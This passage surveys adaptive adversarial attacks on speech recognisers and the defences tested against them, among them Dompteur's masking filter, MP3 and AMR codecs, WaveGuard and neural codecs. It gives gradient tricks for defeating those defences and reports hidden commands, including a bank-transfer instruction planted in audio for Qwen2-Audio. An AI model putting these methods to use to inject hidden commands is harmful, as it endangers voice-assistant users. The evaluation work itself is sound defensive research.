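To adapt it, Eisenhofer and colleagues put both filters into the computation of the gradient. They set the gradient to zero outside the 200 to 7,000 Hz band. They then multiplied it by the mask:

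$$\nabla_S = \nabla_T \odot M$$

Here $\nabla_T$ is the gradient with respect to the filtered spectrum, $\nabla_S$ is the gradient with respect to the spectrum before filtering, and $\odot$ is cell-by-cell multiplication. If the filter deletes a cell, $\nabla_S$ is zero there, so only cells that reach the network contribute to the attack's update.

Eisenhofer and colleagues attacked 50 recordings of about five seconds each. The target was always the sentence "send secret financial report", and each attack could take up to 2,000 steps. They ran the experiment at four learning rates (0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1), which set the size of each step. (One of their tables prints 0.01 for the second rate, but the text gives 0.1, which also fits the results better.) Attacks with smaller steps were generally quieter but got stuck more often, so for each recording they kept the quietest successful attack from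 the four runs.

For comparison, they ran the 2018 attack on unmodified Kaldi with and without its hiding step. The table gives SNRseg for successful attacks only, and a lower value means more noise. The column for ordinary speech shows how much each setting reduces accuracy.

| System | WER on ordinary speech | Successful attacks | Mean SNRseg | SNRseg of quietest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
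| Kaldi, attack without hiding | 5.90% | 50 of 50 | 5.80 dB | 14.44 dB |
| Kaldi, attack with hiding | 5.90% | 37 of 50 | 8.71 dB | 18.50 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 6.10% | 50 of 50 | 3.36 dB | 10.63 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 3 | 6.13% | 50 of 50 | 0.85 dB | 8.31 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 6.45% | 46 of 50 | −4.71 dB | 5.53 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 6.68% | 27 of 50 | −7.14 dB | 3.23 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 7.37% | 2 of 50 | −15.62 dB | −13.56 dB |
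| Dompteur, Φ = 13 | 7.74% | 2 of 50 | −13.71 dB | −11.73 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 7.83% | 0 of 50 | none | none |

When the filter deleted only what the hearing model classes as inaudible, the adaptive attack succeeded every time. Wider margins made successful attacks noisier and, above 6 dB, much rarer. Successes fell most sharply between 9 and 12 dB, from 27 to 2. None of the 50 attempts at 14 dB succeeded, although a sample that small can't rule out a true success rate of a few per cent.

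The quietest successful attack matters as much as the average one, because an attacker can often choose the carrier. At $\Phi = 9$, the noise had about five times the energy of the speech in the average successful attack, but only half the energy of the speech in the quietest.

The masking filter seems to provide nearly all of the defence. In a separate test, Eisenhofer and colleagues switched it off and attacked six recognisers that had only band limits, using 20 recordings for each and up to 1,000 steps. Narrower bands made some attacks fail, and 11 of 20 succeeded with a band of 300 to 3,000 Hz. But the attacker moved the perturbation into the remaining frequencies, and successful attacks were about equally noisy at every width, with a mean SNRseg between 7.3 and 8.5 dB.

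### Where 24.33 dB comes from

The headline figure is the difference between the table's mean for the hiding attack on Kaldi and its mean for the adaptive attack on Dompteur at $\Phi = 12$.

$$8.71 - (-15.62) = 24.33 \text{ dB}$$

Eisenhofer and colleagues describe this as an average of 24.33 dB of added perturbation. That figure is a change in the ratio of speech to noise, not the level of the noise. They also state that the perturbation has on average ten times the energy of the original speech, but an SNRseg of −15.62 dB corresponds to about 36 times.

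The Kaldi average covers 37 recordings, but the Dompteur average covers only two, with values of −13.56 and −17.69 dB, and excludes the 48 failures. Eisenhofer and colleagues don't report how noisy the attacks on Kaldi were for those two recordings, so part of the gap may come from comparing different recordings.

At $\Phi = 0$, where all 50 attacks succeeded, the gap is much smaller:

$$8.71 - 3.36 = 5.35 \text{ dB}$$

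That is about 3.4 times as much noise energy for the same speech. Even this comparison favours Dompteur, because the attack on Kaldi was built to hide its changes and the adaptive attack wasn't. Compared with a version of the Kaldi attack that doesn't hide its changes, the gap at $\Phi = 0$ is 2.44 dB.

The learning rate also affects how much noise the attack adds. Both successes at $\Phi = 12$ came from the two highest learning rates, which produce a lot of noise even when there is no defence. Against unmodified Kaldi without hiding, raising the learning rate from 0.05 to 1 lowered the mean SNRseg from 5.80 dB to −13.68 dB.

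The headline figure can be broken down using the results for each learning rate. At the two rates that produced the successes on Dompteur, attacks on Kaldi without hiding averaged −8.54 and −13.68 dB, with a midpoint of −11.11 dB.

| Change | Mean SNRseg before and after | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Kaldi without hiding the changes | 8.71 to 5.80 dB | 2.9 dB |
| Take larger steps | 5.80 to −11.11 dB | 16.9 dB |
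| Attack Dompteur at Φ = 12 instead of Kaldi | −11.11 to −15.62 dB | 4.5 dB |

This breakdown is rough because the averages cover different recordings. The filter's effect on this attack was also more than 4.5 dB, because small steps never succeeded at $\Phi = 12$ and the attack had to take large ones. But an attacker who finds a noisy solution with large steps can then reduce the noise with small ones, much as Carlini and Wagner did with their shrinking cap. The attack on Dompteur had no similar stage, so its results don't show how much of the 16.9 dB was necessary.

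### Birdsong, music and longer commands

An attacker can also hide a command in a recording that contains no speech. Eisenhofer and colleagues repeated the attack with 50 recordings of birdsong and 50 of music, and again kept the quietest successful result from the four learning rates.

| System | Birdsong: successes | Birdsong: mean SNRseg | Music: successes | Music: mean SNRseg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
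| Kaldi, attack without hiding | 50 of 50 | 11.83 dB | 45 of 50 | 23.26 dB |
| Kaldi, attack with hiding | 5 of 50 | 17.76 dB | 3 of 50 | 28.06 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 9.58 dB | 50 of 50 | 26.35 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 31 of 50 | −2.15 dB | 45 of 50 | 16.03 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 5 of 50 | −12.25 dB | 3 of 50 | 1.94 dB |

At wide margins, birdsong and music follow the same pattern as speech. Eisenhofer and colleagues report losses of up to 24.08 dB for birdsong and 21.32 dB for music, measured against the attack without hiding. The speech figure on that baseline is 21.42 dB, so the losses for speech and birdsong are less similar than they appear from the headline speech figure.

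With music and $\Phi$ at zero, the filter gave no protection by this measure. The attack succeeded more often than against undefended Kaldi, and with 3 dB less noise relative to the carrier. Music also gave the only positive mean SNRseg at $\Phi = 12$. Eisenhofer and colleagues explain that the energy of music varies more over time, which makes SNRseg less sensitive to added noise. They say that the music files sound about as distorted as the others, and their listening test included music.

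The amount of noise an attack adds also depends on the length of the command. The standard target required about 4.8 speech sounds per second of recording. At $\Phi = 0$, Eisenhofer and colleagues tried rates from 1 to 20 per second, with 20 attacks at each. The noise generally grew with the rate up to about 12 per second, then levelled off. An attacker with a short command or a long recording should therefore have an easier task than in the main experiment. They did not repeat this test at $\Phi = 12$, where a shorter command might have turned some of the 48 failures into successes.

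### The attacker can move the threshold

Dompteur has to compute its hearing thresholds from the altered recording because it never receives the original. This gives the attacker some control over which cells the filter deletes.

This leaves a gap in the argument that surviving attacks must be audible. The filter ensures that every sound reaching the network is loud enough to hear, according to the hearing model, but the attacker's change to that sound may still be too quiet to hear. Suppose the carrier contains the 70 dB tone at 1 kHz, and the attacker adds a 55 dB component at the same frequency. Under the formulas of Qin and colleagues, the tone masks anything there below 61.6 dB, so the model predicts that nobody will hear the addition. But the cell as a whole is still at about 70 dB, so the filter lets it through. The network then receives a tone 1.4 dB louder or 1.7 dB softer than the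 original, depending on whether the two waves reinforce or oppose each other.

Small changes have a larger effect on cells near the cutoff. If a cell is at 50.0 dB and its cutoff is 50.1 dB, the filter deletes it and the network receives silence. If the attacker raises the level to 50.2 dB, the whole cell passes and the network receives a 50 dB sound. This requires adding only about 2% to the cell's amplitude, which takes a component at roughly 17 dB. The attacker can also delete parts of the carrier by pushing a cell just below its cutoff or by making a neighbouring sound slightly louder.

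A wider margin raises the cutoff but doesn't remove this effect, since a small change can still switch a cell on or off wherever the cutoff lies. Wider margins leave fewer cells for the attacker to use, which may be why they made the attack so much harder. Nobody appears to have tested whether an attacker could switch enough cells to produce a chosen sentence.

The published attack could not search for such changes, because its gradient treats the mask as fixed. This is mathematically correct almost everywhere, since the mask is flat on either side of the cutoff. But the mask jumps from 0 to 1 at the cutoff, so it can cause gradient masking, as rounding the samples can. The gradient in a deleted cell is exactly zero, even if making that cell slightly louder would complete the attack.

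An attacker could try the usual remedy and replace the jump with a smooth curve when computing the gradient. Write $s_k$ for the amplitude in cell $k$, $L_k$ for its level in decibels and $H_k$ for its threshold. A smooth mask is

$$m_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(L_k - H_k - \Phi)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ sets how gradual the change is. As $\tau$ shrinks towards zero, this becomes Dompteur's mask. The filtered amplitude is $t_k = s_k m_k$, and its derivative with respect to the amplitude in any cell $j$ is

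$$\frac{\partial t_k}{\partial s_j} = m_k\,\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial s_j} + s_k\,\frac{m_k(1-m_k)}{\tau}\left(\frac{\partial L_k}{\partial s_j} - \frac{\partial H_k}{\partial s_j}\right)$$

The published attack uses only the part before the plus sign. The rest describes how a change moves a cell towards or away from its cutoff, by altering either the cell's level or the threshold. This second part is largest for cells close to the cutoff. The attacker would still have to check every result against the real, hard filter, because a recording that works against the smooth version may fail against it.

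In the code that Eisenhofer and colleagues released, the attack recomputes the hearing thresholds after each batch of steps, whereas the 2018 attack computed them once from the original recording. Recomputing lets the attack adjust to threshold shifts caused by its own changes to the audio, but it can't optimise its changes to cause them.

The results for different step sizes suggest that the filter obstructs the search. Against Kaldi without hiding, the smallest steps succeeded with all 50 recordings. Against Dompteur at $\Phi = 6$, they succeeded with only 10, while the largest steps succeeded with 43, so solutions existed for most of the recordings on which small steps failed. Large steps may have found them partly by happening to carry cells across the cutoff. At $\Phi = 12$ even large steps nearly always failed, which could mean that solutions are rare or that this attack can't find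 them.

### An attack with no reason to be quiet

Dompteur is meant to make successful attacks audible, so the most informative test would look for the quietest attack that works. The published adaptive attack minimises only the recogniser's loss for the target sentence. It has no penalty for noise and no equivalent of the gate that Schönherr and colleagues used to keep changes near the threshold. The SNRseg values in the table therefore measure the noise left by this particular attack, and a better attack might succeed with less.

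Adding such a penalty would probably make the attack less reliable. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) uses a model of hearing while generating the attack, rather than to clean up a finished one. The resulting attacks had a better signal-to-noise ratio and did better with listeners, but the word error rate rose. A quieter attack on Dompteur might likewise succeed less often. It could still be a stronger attack by Dompteur's own standard, since a few quiet successes would count more against its claim than many loud ones.

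Eisenhofer and colleagues tested a hiding attack that ignored the filter and a filter-aware attack without hiding, but they report no results for the two combined. The released code has separate settings for the adaptive attack and the hiding margin, so combining them may take little work. An attacker who did both would be close to the one that Shamsaie and Modarressi assume in their 2026 defence for voice assistants, where the perturbation has to stay below the carrier's masking threshold.

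### How Eisenhofer and colleagues defend the test

Eisenhofer and colleagues give several replies to doubts about the attack's strength. In one, they plot the word error rate over the 2,000 steps and argue that a longer run would be unlikely to help because the rate had levelled off. The plot is good evidence for that, but weaker evidence that no better attack exists, because a search also levels off when it gets stuck in a local optimum. They report that this happened when the attack used small steps.

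Eisenhofer and colleagues also stress that they gave the attacker complete knowledge of the model, fed the recordings straight into the recogniser, and picked a combination of recordings and target sentence to be easy. Because the attacker had these advantages, its failures at wide margins are stronger evidence for the defence. An attacker who lacked access to the model or played the sound through a loudspeaker would probably have to add more noise. They suggest that a smaller margin might be enough in such conditions, but they didn't test this.

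Neither argument corrects the gradient or adds an incentive to keep the perturbation quiet. Full knowledge of a defence helps only if the attack uses it. Direct input is realistic for some systems, such as services that transcribe uploaded files.

They recommend a margin of at least 12 dB against an attacker with full access. They acknowledge that attacks using other recordings and target sentences might still succeed at the strictest setting, and call for research on new attack strategies. They also had 355 people rate the sound quality of a small selection of successful attacks, which is more direct evidence of audibility than SNRseg.

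### A later test of the same idea

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication of Dompteur and no published attack that improves on the original one. The closest later experiment is by Shah and Raj, who don't cite Dompteur but tested a very similar filter in 2024. They deleted every cell below the masking threshold, with no margin and no band limits, and trained a Conformer, a newer kind of speech recogniser, on 960 hours of audiobooks. (Their code presumably avoids the errors in their printed formulas, which would make the filter delete almost everything.)

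They compared the filtered spectrum with two unfiltered inputs, the plain logarithmic spectrum and the 80-band log-mel spectrum that Whisper and most other modern recognisers use. For the targeted test, they ran Qin and colleagues' attack on ten recordings.

| Input to the recogniser | WER on clean speech | SNR of the attacked files | WER against the attacker's phrase | Added WER in ordinary noise |
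|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-mel spectrum | 5.25% | 21.3 dB | 6.62% | 23.73 points |
| Plain log spectrum | 4.66% | 15.0 dB | 3.68% | 21.93 points |
| Spectrum with masked cells deleted | 5.71% | 10.8 dB | 19.12% | 26.75 points |

The filter made the attack 10.5 dB noisier than it was with the usual log-mel input. Switching from log-mel to the plain spectrum, without deleting anything, accounts for 6.3 dB of that. The remaining 4.2 dB is the better estimate of the filter's effect, and it is similar to the 2.4 to 5.4 dB gap for Dompteur at $\Phi = 0$. The agreement is only approximate, because the two experiments used different recognisers, attacks and noise measures, and ten recordings is a small sample.

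The filter did worse in an untargeted attack, where the same noise levels harmed recognition much more with the filtered spectrum than with the plain one. Eisenhofer and colleagues left untargeted attacks out of Dompteur's evaluation because such attacks are fairly easy to carry out and less threatening in practice.

Shah and Raj's results also suggest that tests on clean speech understate how much the filter reduces accuracy. With background noise and other everyday distortions, the filtered recogniser lost more accuracy than either unfiltered one. Eisenhofer and colleagues measured accuracy only on read sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* collection, most of which was recorded in quiet conditions.

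The attack on the filtered spectrum also reproduced the target phrase less accurately than the attacks on the other inputs, with a word error rate of 19%. Shah and Raj suspect the cause is gradient masking from the filter's abrupt jumps, which Dompteur's mask also has.

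## Compression and speech re-synthesis as defences

Dompteur deletes the quiet parts of the spectrum and uses a recogniser trained on what remains. Other defences leave the recogniser unchanged. They reduce each recording to a compact description, then rebuild a waveform from it and pass that to the recogniser. If the description keeps only what listeners need, this process should remove inaudible perturbations while preserving speech.

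Compression and speech re-synthesis looked very strong against attackers who did not account for them. Their results against adaptive attackers depend heavily on how well the attacker can compute a gradient through the compression.

### MP3 and mobile-phone codecs

A codec is a pair of programs that compress sound and restore it. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) tested the codecs MP3 and AMR, which was designed for speech on mobile phones, as defences in *ADAGIO*. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack to make 500 altered recordings, each meant to be transcribed as a randomly chosen phrase, and compressed them before giving them to DeepSpeech.

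| Compression | WER on clean speech | WER on attacked speech | Attacks that produced the target phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 128.7% | 92.45% |
| AMR | 48.8% | 66.6% | 0% |
| MP3 | 40.0% | 78.0% | 0% |

Both codecs stopped every targeted attack, but neither fully restored the original words. After MP3 compression, DeepSpeech made almost twice as many errors on attacked speech as on clean speech. Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues (2020), in *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition*, found that MP3 also reduced errors from attacks in four other recognisers without removing them all. It made recognition worse when the noise was ordinary.

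Das and colleagues assumed an attacker who didn't know about the compression. They wrote that an adaptive attack was "prohibitively slow" and often failed to converge. Carlini and Wagner, whose attack they used, did make recordings that still produced the target phrase after MP3 compression. The distortion was about 15 dB larger than without MP3, so the perturbation's peak was between five and six times as high. Carlini and Wagner gave no success rate or bit rate for this test, so it shows that such attacks exist but not how reliably an attacker can make them.

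### Getting a gradient through a codec

An MP3 encoder rounds numbers, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Carlini and Wagner avoided this problem with a straight-through gradient. The attacker runs the real codec, $g$, gives its output to the recogniser and computes the loss. When carrying the gradient back, the attacker skips the codec, as if it had returned its input unchanged:

$$\nabla_x\,\ell(g(x),t) \approx \nabla_z\,\ell(z,t)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

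Here $z$ is the sound that comes out of the codec. If that sound closely matches the input, a change that would help the attack when made after compression will usually also help when made before it. Some steps go in the wrong direction, but Carlini and Wagner report that the errors average out.

The straight-through gradient is the simplest form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). In BPDA, the attacker runs the real transformation in the forward pass but uses a differentiable substitute to compute the gradient. The substitute can be as crude as "output equals input" or as detailed as a full copy of the transformation.

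The crude version of the attack works only when the codec changes the waveform very little. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested it against systems that identify speakers. It easily defeated MP3 and AAC at variable bit rates, where the encoder uses more data for complex passages. At constant bit rates, an attack with a fixed cap on the perturbation did no better than one that ignored the codec. An attack without a cap could still succeed against constant-rate MP3, but its SNR was about 35 dB, compared with 53 dB for an attack on the undefended system.

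Chen, Zhao and colleagues compared the codecs' outputs with their inputs and found that the variable-rate codecs changed the sound much less than the constant-rate ones. They concluded that attacking the constant-rate codecs requires a better substitute gradient, which they left to future work. Their results therefore don't show how well the constant-rate codecs would resist an attacker with a better gradient.

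### Comparing two transcripts

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) uses transformations to detect attacks rather than remove them. It transcribes each recording before and after a transformation $g$, and flags the recording as an attack if the two transcripts differ too much. It measures the difference by character error rate (CER), the fewest single-character edits that turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one.

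These defences rely on attacks being more fragile than ordinary speech. In one example, DeepSpeech transcribed an altered recording as "browse to evil dot com". After the defenders reduced each audio sample to six bits, DeepSpeech output almost exactly what the speaker had said, "I'm sure I don't know what you're talking about". The same reduction did not change its transcript of a clean recording of that sentence.

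Hussain and colleagues tried five transformations:

- **Quantisation** rounds each sample to one of 64 levels.
- **Downsampling** reduces the number of samples per second and then fills in the missing ones by interpolation.
- **Filtering** weakens very low and very high frequencies.
- **Mel extraction and inversion** reduces the sound to 80 frequency bands and rebuilds a waveform from them.
- **Linear predictive coding (LPC)** describes the speech with a simple model of the vocal tract and rebuilds it from that.

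They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean recording, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Against attackers who ignored the defence, all five transformations scored at least 0.91, and they did best against targeted attacks. The masked attack of Qin and colleagues was especially fragile, and the speech recogniser Lingvo often recovered the original words once a transformation had disturbed the perturbation.

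### Rebuilding speech from a compact description

Mel extraction reduces the sound to a log-mel spectrum, the input that Whisper and most other modern recognisers use. It discards the phase, which records where each frequency is in its cycle, and keeps the magnitudes, $|X|$. A matrix $B$ then adds neighbouring frequencies together into bands, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones:

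$$M = \log(B\,|X|)$$

Many different sounds have the same mel spectrum, so inversion can only estimate the original. It undoes the logarithm, spreads each band's energy back over individual frequencies with an approximate inverse of $B$, and uses an iterative algorithm to find phases that fit together into a plausible waveform.

The mel bands keep most of the information such a recogniser would have used, including much of the perturbation. Hussain and colleagues attribute the disruption to the two estimation steps, which give the rebuilt sound a slightly different mel spectrum from the original. The defence may therefore work more because of reconstruction errors than because it resembles hearing. Testing this would require a bottleneck that distorts the waveform just as much but is not based on perception, and none of their other transformations meets both conditions.

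LPC predicts each sample as a weighted sum of the samples before it. With 20 weights, as in WaveGuard's main setting,

$$x(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} a_k\,x(n-k) + e(n)$$

The weights $a_k$ describe the resonances of the throat and mouth, which shape vowels and consonants. The remainder $e(n)$ represents the source of the sound, such as the buzz of the vocal cords or the hiss of breath. LPC computes the weights that minimise the average of $e(n)^2$ over each 25-millisecond window. A new window starts every 12.5 milliseconds, so 1,600 weights describe a second of sound that originally had 16,000 samples.

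WaveGuard rebuilds the speech by discarding $e(n)$ and passing random noise through the same resonances, which produces something like a whisper. The new waveform matches the original only in its general shape over time and frequency. A perturbation survives only if it changes the weights, and so alters the phonetic content of the speech.

### Attacking both transcripts

An attacker who knows about WaveGuard needs the recogniser to output the target phrase both before and after the transformation. Hussain and colleagues therefore gave the attack a loss with two parts:

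$$\text{minimise } \; \ell(x+\delta,\,t) + \ell(g(x+\delta),\,t) \quad \text{with every sample of } \delta \text{ below } \varepsilon$$

The cap $\varepsilon$ is in units of 16-bit audio, where samples run from −32,768 to 32,767. Each attack ran for 5,000 steps. Whenever both transcripts matched the target exactly, the attack reduced the cap by 20% and continued.

The straight-through gradient was enough for quantisation and filtering. Hussain and colleagues wrote differentiable copies of the other three transformations to compute the gradient, but still used the real transformations in the forward pass. The table gives the results on 100 recordings. "Mean peak" is the average amplitude of the perturbation's largest sample, and the next column compares it with the peak of the speech.

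| Transformation | Starting cap | Mean peak | Peak relative to speech | Exact target phrase after transformation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 81 | −45.3 dB | not applicable | not applicable |
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | −44.1 dB | 72% | 0.45 |
| Quantisation | 500 | 215 | −36.7 dB | 81% | 0.11 |
| Downsampling | 500 | 342 | −32.7 dB | 78% | 0.31 |
| Mel inversion | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0% | 0.97 |
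| LPC | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0% | 0.94 |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0% | 0.92 |
| LPC | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0% | 0.77 |
| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 31% | 0.48 |
| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 73% | 0.21 |

Quantisation, filtering and downsampling failed at small perturbations. An AUC well below 0.5 means the two transcripts of an attack matched more closely than the two transcripts of clean speech, so the detector scored the attacks as less suspicious than the clean speech.

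Mel inversion and LPC still worked when the perturbation was capped at 500 and failed only at a cap of 4,000. At that cap, the mean peak of the perturbation was 30 times as high for mel inversion and 27 times as high for LPC as on the undefended recogniser. The paper's text gives a mean peak of 2,479 for mel inversion, slightly higher than the figure in its table. Hussain and colleagues tried no caps between 1,000 and 4,000, so the smallest perturbation that defeats either defence could be well below the figure in the table.

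The attack also had a stricter goal than it needed. With mel inversion, WaveGuard flagged a recording only if the CER between the two transcripts exceeded 0.33. "Browse to evil dot com" has 22 characters including spaces, so the second transcript could get seven of them wrong without the recording being flagged. But the attack only started to make its perturbation quieter once both transcripts matched the target exactly. A looser goal would not have been enough at a cap of 500, where the transcripts after mel inversion were on average 44% away from the target. At higher caps, an attack that accepted near misses might have succeeded with less noise.

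The results for LPC depended on which gradient the attack used. With the straight-through gradient, WaveGuard detected every attack, even when Hussain and colleagues raised the cap to 16,000, which allowed perturbations with a higher peak than the speech itself. With the differentiable copy, attacks with a mean peak of 2,167 defeated it. LPC rebuilds the sound from fresh noise, so individual output samples have little to do with the corresponding input samples. The straight-through gradient therefore gives the attacker almost no useful guidance, which is why LPC seemed unbreakable in the first attack.

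Hussain and colleagues also gave the attacker the random seed that LPC used to generate its noise. A real defender could draw new noise for every recording, so the attacker would need a perturbation that works for many draws. That should make the attack harder, but Hussain and colleagues didn't test it.

Loudness alone didn't defeat either transformation. When Hussain and colleagues scaled attacks on the undefended recogniser up to a peak of 8,000, WaveGuard still detected nearly all of them. The successful attacks worked because they were louder and also accounted for the transformation.

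### Attacks that only aim for errors

An attacker who only wants the recogniser to make mistakes may not need to know about the transformation. Zhang and colleagues made perturbations that disrupt several speech encoders at once, then tested them on VibeVoice, a recent recogniser they hadn't used to build the attack. They applied three of WaveGuard's transformations before transcription, as well as AudioPure, which cleans audio with a diffusion model.

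| Processing before transcription | WER with random noise | WER with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 103.9% |
| Resampling | 5.3% | 55.8% |
| Mel inversion | 6.6% | 59.0% |
| Quantisation | 3.0% | 73.4% |
| AudioPure | 8.7% | 21.6% |

All four defences reduced the damage, but only AudioPure brought the error rate close to normal. The attack had not been optimised against any of them, so an adaptive version might do more harm. The experiment used the transformations only to repair the sound, and WaveGuard could still have flagged many of these recordings by comparing transcripts. However, this method is generally worse at detecting attacks that only cause errors than attacks that hide a phrase. Against an untargeted attack on DeepSpeech, WaveGuard's accuracy was between 83% and 92%, depending on the transformation.

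### Neural codecs

Neural codecs learn from examples how to compress sound. An encoder network turns short stretches of audio into lists of numbers, a quantiser replaces each list with an entry from a fixed set, and a decoder network rebuilds the waveform. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tested three of these codecs, EnCodec, DAC and Mimi, as defences for Whisper and Wav2Vec 2.0.

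All three use residual vector quantisation, which approximates the encoder's output in several rounds. Each round has its own codebook, a learned list of allowed values. The first round picks the closest entry to the encoder's output, and each later round picks the closest entry to whatever error remains. With $r_1$ for the encoder's output and $Q_k$ for the choice made in round $k$,

$$r_{k+1} = r_k - Q_k(r_k)$$

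and the decoder receives the sum of all the choices. Suppose the encoder outputs the single number 7.3, and the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10. The quantiser picks 5, which leaves an error of 2.3. If the second codebook contains −2, 0 and 2, it picks 2 and the error falls to 0.3. A third codebook with −0.4, 0 and 0.4 brings the total to 7.4. Real codecs do the same with long lists of numbers and much larger codebooks.

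The defender can choose the number of codebooks, called the depth. A shallow codec keeps only a coarse version of the sound, which may remove the perturbation but also damages the speech, while a deep codec preserves both the speech and the perturbation.

### Three attacks on the same codecs

Prescott and colleagues used untargeted attacks with a capped perturbation. They scaled each recording to a peak of 1, so a cap of 0.005 limits each sample of the perturbation to 0.5% of the speech's peak. Each attack ran for 100 steps.

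The unaware attack used projected gradient descent against the recogniser alone, with the codec applied only when measuring the result. The first adaptive attack ran the real codec and used the straight-through gradient. At each step it also used expectation over transformation, averaging the loss over eight copies of the recording with slightly different random noise added, to smooth over the quantiser's jumps.

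The table gives the WER against what the speaker said. MP3 can't go below 8 kilobits per second. The other codecs ran at about 4.5, which corresponds to six codebooks for EnCodec and DAC and 32 for Mimi. All the figures in the row without a codec come from the ordinary attack.

| Codec | Whisper, unaware, cap 0.001 | Whisper, straight-through, cap 0.005 | Whisper, straight-through, cap 0.02 | Wav2Vec 2.0, unaware, cap 0.001 | Wav2Vec 2.0, straight-through, cap 0.005 | Wav2Vec 2.0, straight-through, cap 0.02 |
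|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 76.8% | 95.5% | 10.1% | 17.4% | 34.1% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 59.2% | 107.5% | 17.5% | 21.5% | 30.1% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 21.9% | 55.1% | 16.7% | 21.9% | 47.0% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 7.1% | 24.7% | 5.7% | 6.9% | 18.8% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 7.0% | 16.1% | 6.3% | 5.7% | 14.2% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 7.0% | 23.2% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 13.5% |

On clean speech with no codec, Whisper got 5.3% of words wrong and Wav2Vec 2.0 got 3.9%. The neural codecs therefore appear to undo most of the attacks' damage. MP3 and Opus did much worse, partly because they badly distort speech at such low bit rates. Against the unaware attack on Wav2Vec 2.0, they caused more errors than they prevented.

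But the results for Whisper suggest that the adaptive attack was weaker than it should have been. With EnCodec as the defence, the unaware attack caused 10.5% errors with a cap of 0.001, while the adaptive attack caused only 7.1% with a cap five times as high. An attacker who knows about the codec can always ignore it, so a competent adaptive attack should never do less damage than an unaware one with a smaller cap. Prescott and colleagues ran the adaptive attacks on half as many recordings, but that is unlikely to explain the difference.

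They found the cause by tracking the loss that each attack was trying to raise. With the straight-through gradient, the loss barely moved, even at larger caps, so the error rates were low because the search had made little progress. The same attack broke MP3 much more easily, at least with Whisper. Some of the gap between MP3 and the neural codecs may therefore come from how well the straight-through gradient suits each.

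### Softening the quantiser

Their stronger attack, SoftVQ-PGD, replaces the quantiser's all-or-nothing choice with a weighted average while it computes the gradient. The weight of codebook entry $e_j$ depends on its distance from the value $r$ that the quantiser has to approximate:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\|r-e_j\|^2/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{-\|r-e_i\|^2/\tau}}, \qquad \tilde Q(r) = \sum_j w_j\,e_j$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how soft the choice is. In the earlier example, the real quantiser turns both 7.3 and 7.4 into 5, and its output jumps to 10 only above 7.5. With $\tau = 1$, the soft version turns 7.3 into about 5.6 and 7.4 into about 6.3, so the attacker can see that raising the value moves the output towards 10. The attack gradually lowers $\tau$ from about 1 to 0.1, so the soft choices come to resemble the real ones. Prescott and colleagues always measured the final result with the real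 codec.

This attack raised the loss much further and generally caused the most errors. It also changed which codec settings looked best. Under the unaware attack, the error rate usually fell and then rose again as the depth increased, so a medium depth seemed ideal, apparently because it removed much of the perturbation without ruining the speech.

Under SoftVQ-PGD, errors at shallow and medium depths rose sharply, and most of that advantage disappeared. Adding codebooks tended to reduce errors or make little difference under this attack, although the pattern varied and DAC with Whisper was an exception. A defender who chose a medium depth based on the first test would have accepted worse sound quality for protection that a better attack largely removes.

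SoftVQ-PGD is probably not the strongest possible attack either. Prescott and colleagues used one temperature schedule for every codec and depth, even though the codecs' internal values differ in scale, and they started each attack only once. They present the results as evidence that the choice of attack changes the conclusion, not as worst-case estimates. They also left targeted attacks for future work, so they didn't test whether an attacker could get a chosen sentence through these codecs.

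### Building the attack inside a codec

In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) ran targeted attacks on audio-language models that receive compressed sound. Their attack adjusts the numbers that EnCodec's encoder produces before quantisation, rather than the waveform, and EnCodec's decoder turns the adjusted numbers into sound. During much of the search, every other step also passes that sound through Opus, the usual codec for internet calls, at a random bit rate, and backpropagates through Opus using the straight-through gradient.

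In one test, researchers hid commands, such as one to authorise a bank transfer, in 50 recordings of routine banking requests. The model Qwen2-Audio produced the exact target text in 80% to 88% of cases after Opus compression at 64 kilobits per second or more. The attack also survived MP3 compression in 74% to 90% of cases, although the search for the attack audio had never used MP3. AAC compression blocked almost all of these attacks on Qwen2-Audio, but more than half still worked on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Omni.

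Roh and colleagues attribute this to the perturbation's frequency range. EnCodec's decoder mostly produces changes below 4 kHz, where codecs preserve the most detail. They also ran an attack that adjusted the waveform directly, with the same training and SNR, and it never succeeded in more than 26% of cases. They conclude that working inside the codec lets an attack survive compression.

The comparison attack may just have been weak, though. Its success rate after Opus was 24% at 64 kilobits per second and 26% at 192, where compression is much gentler. If compression had been destroying the perturbation, the success rate should have risen more at the gentler setting. Roh and colleagues also write that no earlier attack had been shown to survive a codec, but they overlook Carlini and Wagner's result with MP3.

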